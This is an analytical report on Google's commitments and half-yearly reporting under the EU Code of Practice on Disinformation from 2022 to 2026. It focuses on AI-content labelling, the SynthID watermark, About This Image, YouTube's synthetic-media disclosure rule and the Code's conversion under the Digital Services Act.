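# Google's generative AI measures under the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation

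## What the Code asks and what Google signed in 2022

The Code of Practice on Disinformation is a voluntary agreement in which technology companies, advertisers, fact-checkers and civil society groups set out what each will do against false and misleading content in the European Union. The first version dates from 2018. In June 2022 a larger group, including Google, signed a strengthened version (the Code). Its Commitment 15, a short passage on artificial intelligence, applies to companies whose AI systems generate or manipulate content. Google accepted this commitment for Search and YouTube. How much Google promised depends on some loose wording and on which of its products the commitment covers.

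The European Commission's *The New Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2022) lists 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 measures for the strengthened Code, up from 16 signatories and 21 commitments in 2018. A commitment is a numbered promise, and the measures under it are the specific actions. The Commission, the EU's executive, published guidance in 2021 on what a stronger code should contain, and the signatories then drafted the text. The Commission does not endorse the Code, but it considers that the Code as a whole meets the expectations in its guidance.

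*The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* (2022) lets signatories choose which measures to accept. Each signatory fills in a subscription document that lists those measures and the services to which each one applies. A signatory that rejects a measure as "not relevant or pertinent" to its services must explain why. It may add measures later, or leave the Code by notifying the Task-force, a standing body of signatories and European experts and regulators that the Commission chairs. The Task-force can also update the commitments, but only by consensus.

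Signatories had six months to carry out the commitments they had accepted and one more month to file a first report. After that, very large platforms report every six months and other signatories once a year. In their reports, signatories respond to qualitative reporting elements (QREs) in prose and to service level indicators (SLIs) with figures, usually for each member state. They publish the reports on a shared website, the Transparency Centre, where they must also post relevant policy changes within 30 days. Very large platforms also agree to pay for independent audits of their compliance.

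The Code itself has no fines. Its drafters linked it to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. Signing up to all the relevant commitments was meant to count as one possible way of reducing those risks. In *Disinformation* (2022), the European Commission's press release on the Code, Commissioner Thierry Breton warned that very large platforms risked fines of up to 6% of global turnover if they repeatedly broke the Code and failed to reduce risks properly. The power to fine comes from the DSA, and the Code became a formal code of conduct under that law only in July 2025.

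### The wording of Commitment 15

Commitment 15 applies to signatories that "develop or operate AI systems" and also disseminate AI-generated or manipulated content, such as deepfakes, through their services. They agree to "take into consideration" the EU AI Act's transparency duties and its list of banned manipulative practices. This wording is weak because a company can consider a rule and still decide not to follow it.

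The AI Act was also only a proposal in 2022, and it said little about this subject. Article 52 of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) would have required providers of AI systems that interact with people to make sure those people knew they were dealing with a machine, unless that was obvious. Anyone using AI to make a deepfake, meaning image, audio or video that would falsely pass as authentic, would have had to disclose that it was artificial. The draft exempted people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity and made exceptions for free expression and the arts. The disclosure duty did not extend to platforms that only hosted deepfakes or to people who posted machine-written text. The adopted law's transparency duties start on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of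 Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

Two of the bans in Article 5 concern manipulation. One covers subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour, and the other covers systems that exploit a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Both apply only where physical or psychological harm results or is likely. If someone faked a recording of a candidate conceding an election the night before the vote, it would mislead many people, but it is hard to see how either ban would apply. Read literally, Commitment 15 therefore does not cover much of the AI disinformation that the Code exists to counter.

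Measure 15.1 requires signatories to "establish or confirm" policies against the banned kinds of manipulation where an AI system produces or alters content, "such as warning users and proactively detect such content". This is the closest Commitment 15 comes to requiring labels or detection, but both appear only as examples, so a company can comply with other policies. A company whose rules already prohibited deceptive media can confirm those rules and need not write new ones. The measure does not define an adequate warning, mention watermarks or set a target for how much AI content a platform should find.

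Measure 15.2 covers a different use of AI, the algorithms that platforms use to detect, moderate and penalise forbidden content and conduct. Signatories must have policies to ensure that these algorithms are trustworthy, respect the rights of end-users and do not themselves manipulate people. Such policies matter to a YouTube creator whose video an automated system removes by mistake. The measure has little to do with chatbots or image generators, and a company could report on it at length without mentioning either.

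Each measure has one prose question. QRE 15.1.1, on generated content, requires signatories to report only their policies against manipulative AI practices, while QRE 15.2.1 requires them to report their "policies and actions" concerning moderation algorithms. Neither measure has an SLI, so Google could answer both questions in full without disclosing how many AI-generated videos it had found, how many it had labelled, how many people saw a warning or how often its detection failed.

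Other parts of the Code require much more detailed reporting. Under Commitment 14, which deals with manipulative behaviour such as fake accounts and impersonation, signatories must count the cases they identify and the actions they take in each member state. They must also report views of and engagement with the content before and after they acted and, where they can calculate it, its share of all content on the service. Commitment 17, on media literacy, requires figures by member state for how often people saw and interacted with a tool, along with data on the reach of campaigns. Commitment 14 lists "malicious deep fakes" among forbidden behaviours, so reports under it could include some figures on AI content. Those figures would cover only malicious cases and would not measure whether YouTube labels ordinary synthetic video.

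Commitment 15 does not require numbers, but the Code could have required platforms to report how many labels they had applied and how many warnings they had displayed. Platforms know these figures even if they cannot reliably detect AI content. They could not reliably count the content they missed, and a poor estimate might be worse than none, but the Code could have left that estimate out. The lack of numbers is also hard to reconcile with Commitment 40, under which the reports should allow "a thorough assessment of the extent of the implementation" for each service and member state, because descriptions of policies are not enough for such an assessment.

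### Google's subscription

Annette Kroeber-Riel, Google's vice president for government affairs and public policy in Europe, signed the company's subscription document on 14 June 2022. In Google's *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* (2022), the company accepted Measures 15.1 and 15.2 for Search and YouTube and left the comment column blank. It also accepted every measure under Commitments 14 and 17 for both services. Google warned in a general note that some of the work might take longer than six months.

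Google declined Commitment 20, under which signatories give users tools to check the origin and edit history of digital content. Under its two measures, signatories develop such tools or technical standards, and join or support the bodies that write the standards. The Code's example is C2PA, a format for attaching information to a file about how it was made.

Google declined Commitment 20 by arguing that the Commission's guidance had described provenance tools as something signatories "could" explore, and that the negotiations had left signatories "encouraged but not expected" to sign up. It added that it would keep considering which tools were pertinent and might update the form. This was an odd reason to give, because the Code provides for explanations based on relevance, and Google did not argue that provenance tools were irrelevant to Search or YouTube. It did give that kind of explanation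 elsewhere in the form. For instance, it turned down Measure 18.1 for Search on the ground that a search engine does not allow content to spread virally. Google used the same argument as for Commitment 20 to decline six of the seven measures in Commitment 22, most of which concern indicators of how trustworthy a source is.

Accepting Commitment 20 would have obliged Google to report regularly on its progress with provenance tools, the milestones it reached and the obstacles it met. It would not have produced statistics, because this commitment has no numerical indicators either. Google declined it but could still build such tools, as it later did with its SynthID watermark, and decide how much to report about them.

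The form opens by describing the three Google services in scope, which are its advertising business, Search and YouTube. Google presented Search as an index of web pages with systems for ranking them, and YouTube as an open platform where anyone can upload a video. The form lists no chatbot, since Google did not launch Bard until 2023 (it renamed it Gemini the following year). Google also stated that by signing, it did not agree that every service the DSA might classify as very large fell within the Code.

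Bard was therefore outside the 2022 subscription. Commitment 15 is addressed to companies that "develop or operate AI systems", which include Google, but signatories specify the services to which each measure applies, and Google specified only Search and YouTube for this commitment. Any reporting on Bard's safeguards was voluntary, and Google could shorten or drop it without breaking a commitment. However, a Bard image that appears in Search results or a YouTube video is AI-generated content on a covered service, and a generative feature built into Search is part of Search. Google could also have added Bard to its subscription at any time, because signatories agree to review their choices regularly and consider new ones.

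### Jourová's call of June 2023

Within a year of the signing, chatbots and image generators had become mass-market products, and the Commission wanted the Code to cover them. On 5 June 2023 Věra Jourová, the Commission vice-president responsible for values and transparency, met the signatories. *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Pingen, 2023) lists generative AI on the agenda with fact-checking, access to data and user empowerment, and quotes Jourová as wanting the Code to "start addressing new threats such as misuse of generative AI".

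That day, Jourová asked signatories that build generative AI into their services to add safeguards so that these services "cannot be used by malicious actors to generate disinformation", as quoted in Bloomberg's *EU Urges Big Tech to Alert Users About AI's 'Dark Sides'* (2023). She named Microsoft's Bing chat and Google's Bard. According to TNW's *Label AI-generated content ‘immediately,’ EU urges big tech* (2023), she also asked signatories whose services might spread such material to install technology to "recognise such content and clearly label this to users". Firstpost reported that she expected the companies to explain their safeguards in July.

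For Google, the request for safeguards fits Bard, which produces content, and the request for detection and labels fits YouTube, which distributes content made by others. The second request is also the main one for Search, because Search leads people to pages and images made by others. Once Google puts generated answers into Search, the request for safeguards applies there too; Jourová's Microsoft example was a chatbot attached to a search engine.

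Labelling is also harder for Search than for YouTube. YouTube can ask the people who upload videos whether they used AI. Search usually can't ask the people who run websites, and Google noted in its 2022 form that it often knows no more about a website than anyone with a web browser could find out. To label a picture in Search, Google has to rely on the picture itself or on information attached to the file.

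In *AI content*, Birchard (2023) reported that Jourová had asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether the company had technology to detect and label AI-written text. By her account, he said yes and added that Google was still improving the technology. This assurance is second-hand and came with no error rate. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Birchard that nothing guaranteed real-time detection and that the results would probably be "far from 100%".

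Jourová wanted the labels "immediately", but the companies had no obligation to comply and faced no sanction if they did not, as Birchard noted. Amending the Code required consensus in the Task-force, which included Google, and a wider commitment from Google required a new subscription document. Within the Code, Jourová made a more modest request for a separate track to discuss generative AI, according to ETCentric's *EU Urges Tech Companies to Label All AI-Generated Content*.

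Bloomberg wrote that the Code did not yet cover the risks of AI-generated content, but Commitment 15 and the mention of deepfakes in Commitment 14 already did. ETCentric, drawing on the technology site TechCrunch, reported more accurately that the Code did not require companies to identify and label deepfakes. Measure 15.1 offered warnings and detection only as examples, and Google's subscription still covered Search and YouTube but not Bard.

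## What Google promised and built, 2023 to 2024

Google filed four half-yearly reports under the Code for 2023 and 2024. For each commitment, signatories state on the reporting form whether they have introduced new measures and whether they plan more in the next six months. The form has no question about what became of the plans in the previous report. This matters for Commitment 15 because Google made a fairly precise promise about labelling AI images in 2023 and did not mention it in its next three answers.

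Google's answers concern provenance metadata, in formats such as C2PA or IPTC (a standard for photo files), and SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. SynthID adds a signal to the content itself that people do not notice but software can detect.

| Period | New measures on AI content | Plans | Answers Google marked as repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | None | Search: IPTC metadata and labels for AI images. YouTube: none | Search, on manipulative AI |
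| July–December 2023 | About This Image; announcement of YouTube's disclosure rule | Search: wider use of SynthID. YouTube: disclosure and labels | Search, on manipulative AI and on moderation algorithms |
| January–June 2024 | YouTube's disclosure tool; wider removal requests; membership of C2PA; SynthID for text and video | Search: the same SynthID passage. YouTube: the labels it had already introduced | Both services, on manipulative AI |
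| July–December 2024 | Work on a new C2PA version; announcement of C2PA data in About This Image | Search: the same SynthID passage. YouTube: its existing rule | Both services, on manipulative AI |

Each time it was asked about new measures, Google answered "yes" for both services, but several of the items it listed had little to do with disinformation. For January to June 2023, it listed only a progress update on its AI Principles, the company's ethics rules for AI. For July to December 2024, it listed a $120 million fund for AI education, AI policy recommendations to governments, and the Nobel Prize that Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind won for predicting protein structures. Nothing on that list was specific to YouTube. In none of the four answers did Google mention the Code's Task-force working group on generative AI, which would have been more relevant.

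Much of the other text is old. On manipulative uses of AI, Google gave the same answer for Search in all four reports, taken from its first report under the Code in January 2023. The answer is a policy against audio, video and images manipulated to deceive people about events that did not happen. Google (2025) lists this policy among those that govern what can appear in Search features, such as knowledge panels (boxes of key facts about a person or topic). The policy therefore doesn't cover the ordinary list of web results, which is the main part of the service.

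Google marked the text as repeated and said it had "no new information to share now". Measure 15.1 allows this, but the reply had little substance for the first report after Jourová's call for safeguards.

Some of the copying was careless. In all four reports, Google wrote that it was sharing details of an internal monitoring tool "for the first time". Google had revised its AI Principles by the time it filed the last report. In that report, it removed the statement that the principles rule out certain applications from its answer for Search, but left it in the answer for YouTube in the next column.

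In its answer on moderation algorithms for January to June 2023, Google wrote that YouTube audits its machine-learning systems for unintended bias, such as gender bias, and retrains them when it finds mistakes. Google also left this useful information out of its next three answers. It used much of the space in those answers to describe YouTube's labels for synthetic video, which belong under Measure 15.1. On moderation, it wrote that AI was making the work faster and more accurate, but gave no error rate.

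### The promise on image metadata

In its report for January to June 2023, Google wrote that Search "commits to leveraging IPTC Photo Metadata Standard" to tag images from Google's AI as the company rolled out image generators over the next year. Creators and publishers would be able to add similar tags to their own images, and Search could then label those images as AI-generated. This was close to what Jourová had asked for and would have given Search information it usually lacks.

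Google's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for July to December 2023 does not mention the plan in its answer on Commitment 15. Instead, Google wrote that Search "hopes" SynthID can work alongside other solutions, that SynthID "could be expanded" to other AI models, and that Search was excited about the potential of making it available to third parties. This wording is much weaker than a commitment, and nobody can check later whether Google followed through. Google repeated the passage in both reports for 2024.

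Elsewhere in the report for July to December 2023, Google described the launch of SynthID as a continuation of its work on "metadata tags to images". SynthID puts a watermark in the pixels, not in the metadata, but the wording suggests that Google saw it as a way to keep the first half of its promise, which concerned its own images. A watermark may well suit that purpose better, since it is harder to lose than a metadata tag.

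SynthID could not deliver the second half of Google's promise. If a newspaper illustrates an article with a picture from another company's generator, the picture has no SynthID watermark, and the newspaper needs another way to tell Search that AI made it. In September 2024, Google responded by announcing that About This Image would read C2PA metadata. If a file contains such metadata, Google wrote, users "will be able to" see whether someone created or edited the image with AI tools. Google was still using the future tense in its report for the second half of 2024. The plan also fell short of the label in Search that Google had promised in 2023, because users have to open the About This Image panel.

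The Commitment 15 answers don't show whether Google kept, changed or abandoned its plan to add IPTC tags to its images. It may have added them without reporting it. Few people were checking. In the second half of 2024, a year or more after publishing the report that contained the promise, Google counted 34 unique users who downloaded it.

Google had declined Commitment 20, on provenance tools, so it had no duty to report under it, but it still did part of what the commitment asks. In February 2024 it joined C2PA, the coalition behind the provenance format of the same name, and it later helped write version 2.1 of the format, which is harder to tamper with. Google reported both steps under Commitment 15.

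### How SynthID and About This Image work

Suppose someone uses a Google product to generate a picture of a flooded metro station in Vienna, and the product makes it with Imagen 2, one of Google's image generators. SynthID adds an invisible watermark to the pixels. The person then posts the picture on a website as a real photograph, and it appears in Search. If Google's software detects the watermark, About This Image displays "Made with Google AI" and states that AI made or altered all or part of the image. The panel also shows the image's history, how other sites use and describe it, and any metadata in the file.

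About This Image only helps people who open the panel. Someone who believes a fake image and scrolls past it will never see the notice, and people who are already suspicious are the most likely to look. The panel was also limited to English-language users when Google launched it in October 2023. Google added 40 languages, including French, German, Italian and Spanish, in the first half of 2024. In July 2024 it brought the panel to Circle to Search and Google Lens, which people can use to look up images they find outside Search.

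Whether a user sees a notice also depends on which tool made the picture. Google promised the SynthID watermark for all Imagen 2 images in its "consumer products". A picture from another company's generator may not have one, in which case About This Image has to rely on metadata. Screenshots don't keep the metadata, and many websites remove it from uploaded pictures. The main advantage of a watermark in the pixels is that it should survive both. With either method, a missing notice doesn't show that a picture is real, and users who think it does are worse off than if they had never opened the panel.

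It is unclear from the reports when the notice went live. Under Commitment 17, on media literacy, Google listed it among the measures of late 2023 and wrote that Search "discloses" a watermark when it detects one, but a few lines later listed the same notice among its plans. Google repeated the plan six months later, then removed it without announcing that the work was finished. The summaries at the front of the reports are also inconsistent. In the summary for late 2023, Google wrote that it would "soon" be integrating watermarking and metadata into its latest models. It used the same sentence a year later, shortly after describing SynthID as already introduced.

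Google put most of its account of SynthID for late 2023 under Commitment 17 rather than Commitment 15. In its Commitment 15 answer, Google expressed only a hope about SynthID and did not mention that it had already launched a beta version. Using Commitment 17 is defensible because About This Image helps people judge what they see. But that commitment requires figures on how often people use such tools, and Google published none for About This Image. It did publish them for About This Result, a similar panel for web pages, reporting about 579 million views of the panel's "Source" section in the EU in the second half of 2023 and about 528 million a year later. Google can therefore presumably count how often people open About This Image and how often they find an AI notice there.

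### YouTube's disclosure rule

YouTube went from no announced plans to a working system in less than a year. For the second half of 2023, it answered "no" to the question about plans, but it announced the disclosure rule that November. Google later explained that it sometimes answers "no" because it can't announce a launch in advance. That is understandable for a company with competitors, but it makes the question much less useful.

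The rule took effect with YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* (2024), published on 18 March. Creators must disclose content made with altered or synthetic media if a viewer "could easily mistake [it] for a real person, place, scene, or event". The rule covers a convincing video of a minister giving a speech that never took place, but not a cartoon of the same speech, because YouTube exempts animated and clearly unrealistic content. According to YouTube's help page *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, the rule covers content altered with ordinary editing tools as well as with AI.

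A creator makes the disclosure by choosing the "altered content" setting during upload. A label then appears in the video's expanded description, which viewers have to open. If the video covers a sensitive topic such as health, news, elections or finance, YouTube also puts a more prominent label on the video itself. YouTube's own AI tools make the disclosure automatically. In May 2024, a month before the European elections, YouTube was still telling creators that the description label would appear only in its phone, tablet and TV apps.

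The system relies on creators to be honest, and someone who wants to deceive voters has no reason to disclose AI use. At the launch there was no penalty for failing to disclose. YouTube wrote that it would look at enforcement "in the future" against creators who consistently failed to do so, and that it might add a label itself, especially where a video could mislead people. The 2026 version of YouTube's help page, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, lists penalties that include removal of content and suspension from the YouTube Partner Programme, through which creators earn money. Creators cannot change a label that YouTube has added after a manual review. In 2026 YouTube also began using automatic detection for undisclosed AI content, according to Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI transparency rules with automatic content detection*.

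YouTube's misinformation policy prohibits manipulated content that misleads viewers and may pose "a serious risk of egregious harm", even if the uploader discloses the manipulation. In November 2023 YouTube also promised a way for people to request the removal of synthetic content that imitates their face or voice, and it made this available worldwide in the first half of 2024. Google wrote that, when deciding whether to grant a request, YouTube would consider whether the video is parody or satire and whether the person can be identified, and that it may apply a stricter standard to requests from public officials and well-known people. These criteria protect satire, but they may also make it harder for the politicians most likely to be targeted by election deepfakes to have them removed.

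Google published one figure on the labels for these two years, in a chapter on the European elections rather than under Commitment 15. It reported that YouTube showed the "altered or synthetic" label on its video player more than 40 million times across the EU between 30 May and 16 June 2024. The labels were therefore in wide use within three months. The figure counts displays rather than videos, and Google did not report how many realistic synthetic videos went without a label.

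Under Commitment 14, Google also reported that YouTube removed 1,421 videos containing deceptive manipulated media, including malicious deepfakes, in the EU in the second half of 2024, down from 1,727 in the first half. YouTube removed 217 of the 1,421 before anyone had watched them, and another 181 had more than 10,000 views by the time it acted. Google calls these figures a best estimate and warns that they may be too high, because YouTube's policies do not match the Code's categories exactly. The figures also do not separate AI from other kinds of manipulation. Since the number of videos "identified" is the same as the number removed in every country, they give no information about the deepfakes that YouTube missed.

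### Gemini and the elections of 2024

Jourová had referred to Bard by name in June 2023, but Google did not mention it in either of its Commitment 15 answers for that year. Google wrote about the chatbot, by then called Gemini, mainly in the special chapters on elections. In the chapter on the coming European elections, it said it would "soon" restrict the types of election-related questions that Gemini answers, "out of an abundance of caution". The restriction was in force by the vote in June 2024, and Google still described it in the present tense in its report for the second half of that year.

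This measure was blunt but probably sensible, because a chatbot that declines to answer a question about polling stations cannot get the answer wrong, and a voter can still use Search. However, Google did not explain in these chapters which questions it restricted, in which languages, or how often Gemini answered them anyway. It gave a little more detail on two other safeguards. Gemini's double-check feature, which Google was rolling out across the EU in early 2024, lets people see whether other content on the web supports an answer. In May 2024, Google also extended SynthID to text from the Gemini app and to video from Veo, its video generator.

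Google did not include Gemini in its subscription to Commitment 15, so it reported voluntarily on the chatbot's restrictions and double-check feature. The commitment covered only part of Google's watermarking, because Google had signed up Search, which tells users when it detects a SynthID watermark, but not Gemini, which adds watermarks to its own text. YouTube's labels clearly fall under Commitment 15.

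The rule on election advertisements falls outside Commitment 15 because it concerns Google's advertising business. Google referred readers to its answers under Commitment 1, on advertising, for details of the change. Since mid-November 2023, Google has required verified election advertisers in the EU to disclose synthetic content that "inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events" in images, video or audio. The notice must be clear and easy to see. In July 2024, Google added a checkbox to the campaign settings that advertisers must tick if an advertisement contains such content. For some formats, Google then generates the notice itself.

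Like YouTube's rule, this one depends on disclosure by the person who made the content. Google is better placed to measure disclosure here, because it verifies election advertisers before they can run their advertisements and publishes those advertisements in a public library. It could therefore count how many carried the notice. In the election chapter for the second half of 2024, Google wrote under this policy that it had "no applicable metrics to report at this time".

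In the same chapter, Google concluded that harmful synthetic political content "did not appear to be widespread" on its platforms in 2024, but it gave no method or data for this. Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation introduced by Commission proved successful*, a news report on the platforms' filings of 24 September 2024, supports the general picture that the European elections had escaped massive disinformation campaigns. But this is weak evidence that the labels and limits worked, because the elections might have escaped such campaigns without them.

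## Narrower commitments and a new legal status, 2025 to 2026

On 15 January 2025 Google replaced its 2022 subscription document with one that contains far fewer commitments. Google kept both measures of Commitment 15 for Search and YouTube. It declined Commitment 20 again, for the same reason as in 2022, although it had since joined C2PA and built SynthID.

| Part of the Code | 2022 | January 2025 |
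|---|---|---|
| Commitment 15: AI content and moderation algorithms | Search and YouTube | Search and YouTube |
| Commitment 20: provenance tools for users | Declined | Declined |
| Measure 18.1: design that limits viral spread | YouTube only | Declined |
| Commitment 21: fact-checks and warning labels | Accepted, in whole or in part | Declined |
| Commitment 27: data for vetted researchers | Accepted, in whole or in part | Declined |
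| Commitments 30 to 32: cooperation with fact-checkers | Accepted, in whole or in part | Declined |
| Commitments 4 to 11 and 13: political advertising | Accepted, in whole or in part | Declined |
| Measures 1.1, 1.2 and 2.1: advertising | Google's advertising business | Declined |

Google kept Commitment 14, which covers malicious deepfakes, on the understanding that "approximate reporting based on readily available data is acceptable". Google reports its regular figures on deepfake removals under this commitment, so they will stay approximate.

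The new document omits Gemini, as the old one omitted Bard. Google still describes Search as an index of web pages with systems for ranking them, and does not mention AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries it began showing above some search results in 2024. These are part of Search, so Commitment 15 ought to cover them. But Google also wrote that its commitments for Search and YouTube cover only "organic content", which normally means anything that isn't an advertisement. It is unclear whether AI Overviews count as organic.

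### Google's reasons and its critics

When Google declines a commitment, it usually says the commitment is not "relevant, pertinent and practicable" for its services. Its supporting reasons vary in quality. For political advertising, the reason is simply that Google decided to stop selling political ads in the EU before a new regulation on them took effect in October 2025. Its reason for declining the researcher access commitment is also fairly good. Google argued that Commitment 27 conflicts with Article 40 of the DSA, which gives vetted researchers a legal route to platform data, and a legal route is more useful to them than a voluntary promise.

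The argument on Measure 18.1 is weaker. Google wrote that YouTube and Search already assess and reduce disinformation risks every year under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. But the Code is meant to be one way to do this. A general duty to reduce risk doesn't specify what YouTube will change in its design, and a specific commitment could have specified some of those changes.

On fact-checking, Google wrote that both services offer "other methods for users to assess the factual accuracy of online information", but did not list them in the form. Its half-yearly reports describe tools such as About This Result and YouTube's information panels, which mostly give background on a source or topic. Someone who wants to know whether a particular video is fake needs a verdict on that video, which fact-checkers provide.

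Google gave a more general reason in its report for the second half of 2024. It said the Code was coming under the DSA, so Google had revised its subscription to focus on "reasonable, proportionate and effective measures" suited to its services.

*The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), published by the EFCSN, a network of European fact-checking organisations, rejects this kind of reasoning. The EFCSN found that some platforms had ignored their commitments for years and were now formally abandoning them while still presenting themselves as signatories. It considers the Code fit for purpose. Its members have an interest in the matter, since Commitment 30 concerns resources and support for fact-checkers. But the complaint about the word "signatory" is fair, because a company that has left two whole chapters can use the same label as one that accepted everything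 relevant to it, and few readers will look up the subscription document.

None of the dropped measures required labels on AI content, so the cuts did not directly change how people learn that AI made something, but they probably had an indirect effect. Suppose someone uses another company's generator to fake a video of a bank run and uploads it without an AI label. The video also has no SynthID watermark, so a fact-checker's article may be the first warning anyone sees. Commitments 21 and 31 were about showing users such articles. In June 2025 Google also announced that it would stop showing fact-check summaries in search results.

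The political advertising cuts matter less for AI labels because Google's disclosure rule for election advertisements has little left to cover in the EU once the company stops selling them there.

### What the Digital Services Act changed

On 13 February 2025, four weeks after Google signed its new document, the European Commission and the European Board for Digital Services endorsed the Code as a code of conduct under the DSA. The Board brings together the national regulators that enforce the law. The Commission said the signatories had requested the conversion, which took effect on 1 July 2025. It described the Code as a "relevant benchmark" for compliance with Article 35, the duty to reduce systemic risks.

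The main practical change is that the yearly audit required of very large platforms under Article 37 of the DSA must now also cover their commitments under a code of conduct. The platforms had already promised in the Code to pay for independent audits. For YouTube, the new requirement first applied to a separate code on illegal hate speech, which came under the DSA on 20 January 2025. As Google explained in its response to its second yearly audit, auditors whose opinion is "negative" or "positive with comments" should recommend changes and a timetable for making them. That audit covered the year to 31 May 2025. The disinformation Code was converted a month later, so only a later audit could cover Commitment 15.

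The Code also carries more weight when the Commission judges whether a platform has reduced its risks properly. A platform can cite the commitments it keeps as evidence, but under the DSA's recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of the law), taking part in a code does not by itself prove compliance. The recitals also allow the Commission to take into account a refusal to take part "without proper explanations". Google's reasons for declining commitments could therefore matter in a future case, and stock wording may not be a sufficient explanation.

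Signing the Code is still voluntary, and breaking it is still not in itself a breach of the DSA. If signatories systematically fail to comply, the Commission and the Board may invite them to take action. To fine Google, however, the Commission would have to show that the company had broken one of the DSA's own duties, such as the duty to reduce risks.

This arrangement gives companies a reason to sign up to fewer commitments, because auditors check each one a platform accepts, while the penalty for refusing is uncertain. Google itself links its cuts to the conversion. In Google's defence, a short list of commitments that a company keeps and auditors check may be more useful than a long one that it ignores. Commitment 15 was also easy to keep, since Google can meet Measure 15.1 by confirming policies it already has.

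EU DisinfoLab (2026), a Brussels group that studies disinformation, argued in July 2026 that the Code risked wasting political capital and civil society resources needed to enforce the DSA. It added that a voluntary instrument may not be able to fix problems rooted in platforms' business models. On this view, the number of commitments on Google's list matters much less than whether the Commission uses its existing powers.

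### The reports for 2025

Google filed its report for January to June 2025 in September 2025 and its report for July to December 2025 in March 2026. Going by earlier rounds, a report for January to June 2026 was due in September 2026, but a search in early December found no copy.

In both reports for 2025, Google answered "no" for Search and YouTube to the questions about new and planned measures under Commitment 15. In each of the four previous reports it had listed something new, but some of those lists included items that were not really measures, such as a Nobel Prize.

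For Search, Google's answer on manipulative AI is its manipulated-media policy from January 2023, again marked as repeated. It is hard to tell how much Google uses this policy. In the Commitment 14 answers for July to December 2025, Google (2026) reported 30,609 enforcement actions worldwide in Search features. That total combines manipulated media with medical content, misleading previews and other policies, and has no breakdown by EU country.

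Google changed its answer on moderation algorithms twice. Much of its answer for the second half of 2024 was about its AI Principles. Google dropped these from its report for January to June 2025, keeping only a few sentences on AI-written spam and on recognising searches for explicit content. Six months later, it replaced those sentences with text on ranking signals, live tests, spam detection and the people it pays to rate search results. The new text is more relevant than the AI Principles were, although Google took much of it from its answer under Commitment 14. It still contains little of the information on users' rights that Measure 15.2 calls for, such as how a website owner can challenge a mistaken decision.

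In these answers on AI, Google did not mention AI Overviews or AI Mode, a version of Search in which people put questions to a chatbot, or explain what stops either from misleading people. It did mention both under Commitment 17, as tools for judging information that its media literacy course teaches people to use.

YouTube's answers for the first half of 2025 again misplaced the disclosure rule and labels under moderation algorithms. In its answers for the second half, YouTube (2026) moved them to Measure 15.1, where they belong. It marked the text as repeated with "no new information", which was broadly true.

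One change in the supposedly repeated text is more important. For the first half of the year, Google wrote that AI finds content that may break YouTube's rules and that "reviewers work to confirm" whether it does. For the second half, it wrote that "humans provide critical oversight". The first version implies that a person looks at each flagged video, while the second is compatible with people checking only a sample. YouTube explained under Commitment 14 that its systems sometimes act automatically when they have high confidence that a video breaks the rules. It gave no figure in these answers for how often that happens, which would matter to a creator who loses a video by mistake.

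The form for both halves of 2025 still refers to the "proposal" for the AI Act, which became law in 2024. The wording comes from Commitment 15, so Google is not to blame for it. But the Code's signatories could have corrected it during the conversion process, and a commitment to "take into consideration" a superseded draft is even weaker than it was in 2022.

The useful numbers again appear under other commitments. YouTube estimated from a random sample that it displayed altered or synthetic content labels 5.3 billion times in the EU in the second half of 2025, including 1.05 billion times in Germany. It had reported 40 million displays for 18 days around the 2024 European elections, but that figure covered only the prominent label on the video player, and the new one may include the label in the description. Neither figure shows how many people noticed a label.

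Under Commitment 14, YouTube reported removing 779 videos with deceptive manipulated media in the EU in the second half of 2025, down from 1,421 a year earlier. Fifty of the 779 had more than 10,000 views when they were removed. The figures don't show whether removals fell because there were fewer such videos, because YouTube labelled some that it would once have removed, or because it missed more.

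### What Google launched in the same months

Google introduced several measures for AI content in 2025, though a reader of its Commitment 15 answers would conclude that it did almost nothing new. In May it announced SynthID Detector, a website that checks an uploaded image, video, sound recording or text for the SynthID watermark. In October YouTube began offering members of its Partner Programme likeness detection, which searches for videos that imitate a creator's face. In November Google added a SynthID check for images to the Gemini app and began attaching C2PA metadata to pictures from its newest image generator.

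Most of the gaps concern tools that Google had no duty to report. SynthID Detector is not part of Search or YouTube, so Google did not have to list it under Commitment 15. Google (2025) still described the tool in the summary at the front of its report for January to June, explaining that the portal highlights the parts of a file most likely to carry a watermark. The check in the Gemini app also belongs to a service outside Google's subscription to the Code. Google had reported voluntarily on Gemini during the 2024 elections and could have done so again, but it was not obliged to.

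The summary in Google's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for July to December 2025 is much less informative. Google reused the passage on SynthID Detector, including its opening words about what it had announced in the first half of the year, and updated the C2PA version number from 2.1 to 2.2. It gave the same total of "over 10 billion" watermarked items as six months earlier. The summary omits the Gemini app's check, which, unlike SynthID Detector, was open to ordinary users.

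Google reports About This Image under Commitment 17, which explains why the feature is absent from Commitment 15 but not the gaps in Google's answer. For the second half of 2025, Google did not mention C2PA in its description of the feature, so it is unclear from the answer whether Google ever added the C2PA support it had announced in September 2024. It described the watermark only for images from Imagen 2, a 2023 model. Google also wrote that it was "looking at embedding image provenance into Google Search features" so that people could check an image more easily. This would bring Search closer to the labels Google promised in 2023, but a few lines earlier Google had answered "no" to the question about plans.

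Likeness detection is the clearest omission. YouTube is a covered service, October 2025 falls within the reporting period, and Measure 15.1 gives proactive detection as an example of what signatories might do. The tool does not appear in YouTube's answers under Commitments 14 or 17 either. YouTube already lists its privacy process for removing AI imitations under Measure 15.1, and likeness detection helps people find the videos to report through that process. This weakens an objection Google might make, that the tool protects creators' privacy and has little to do with disinformation.

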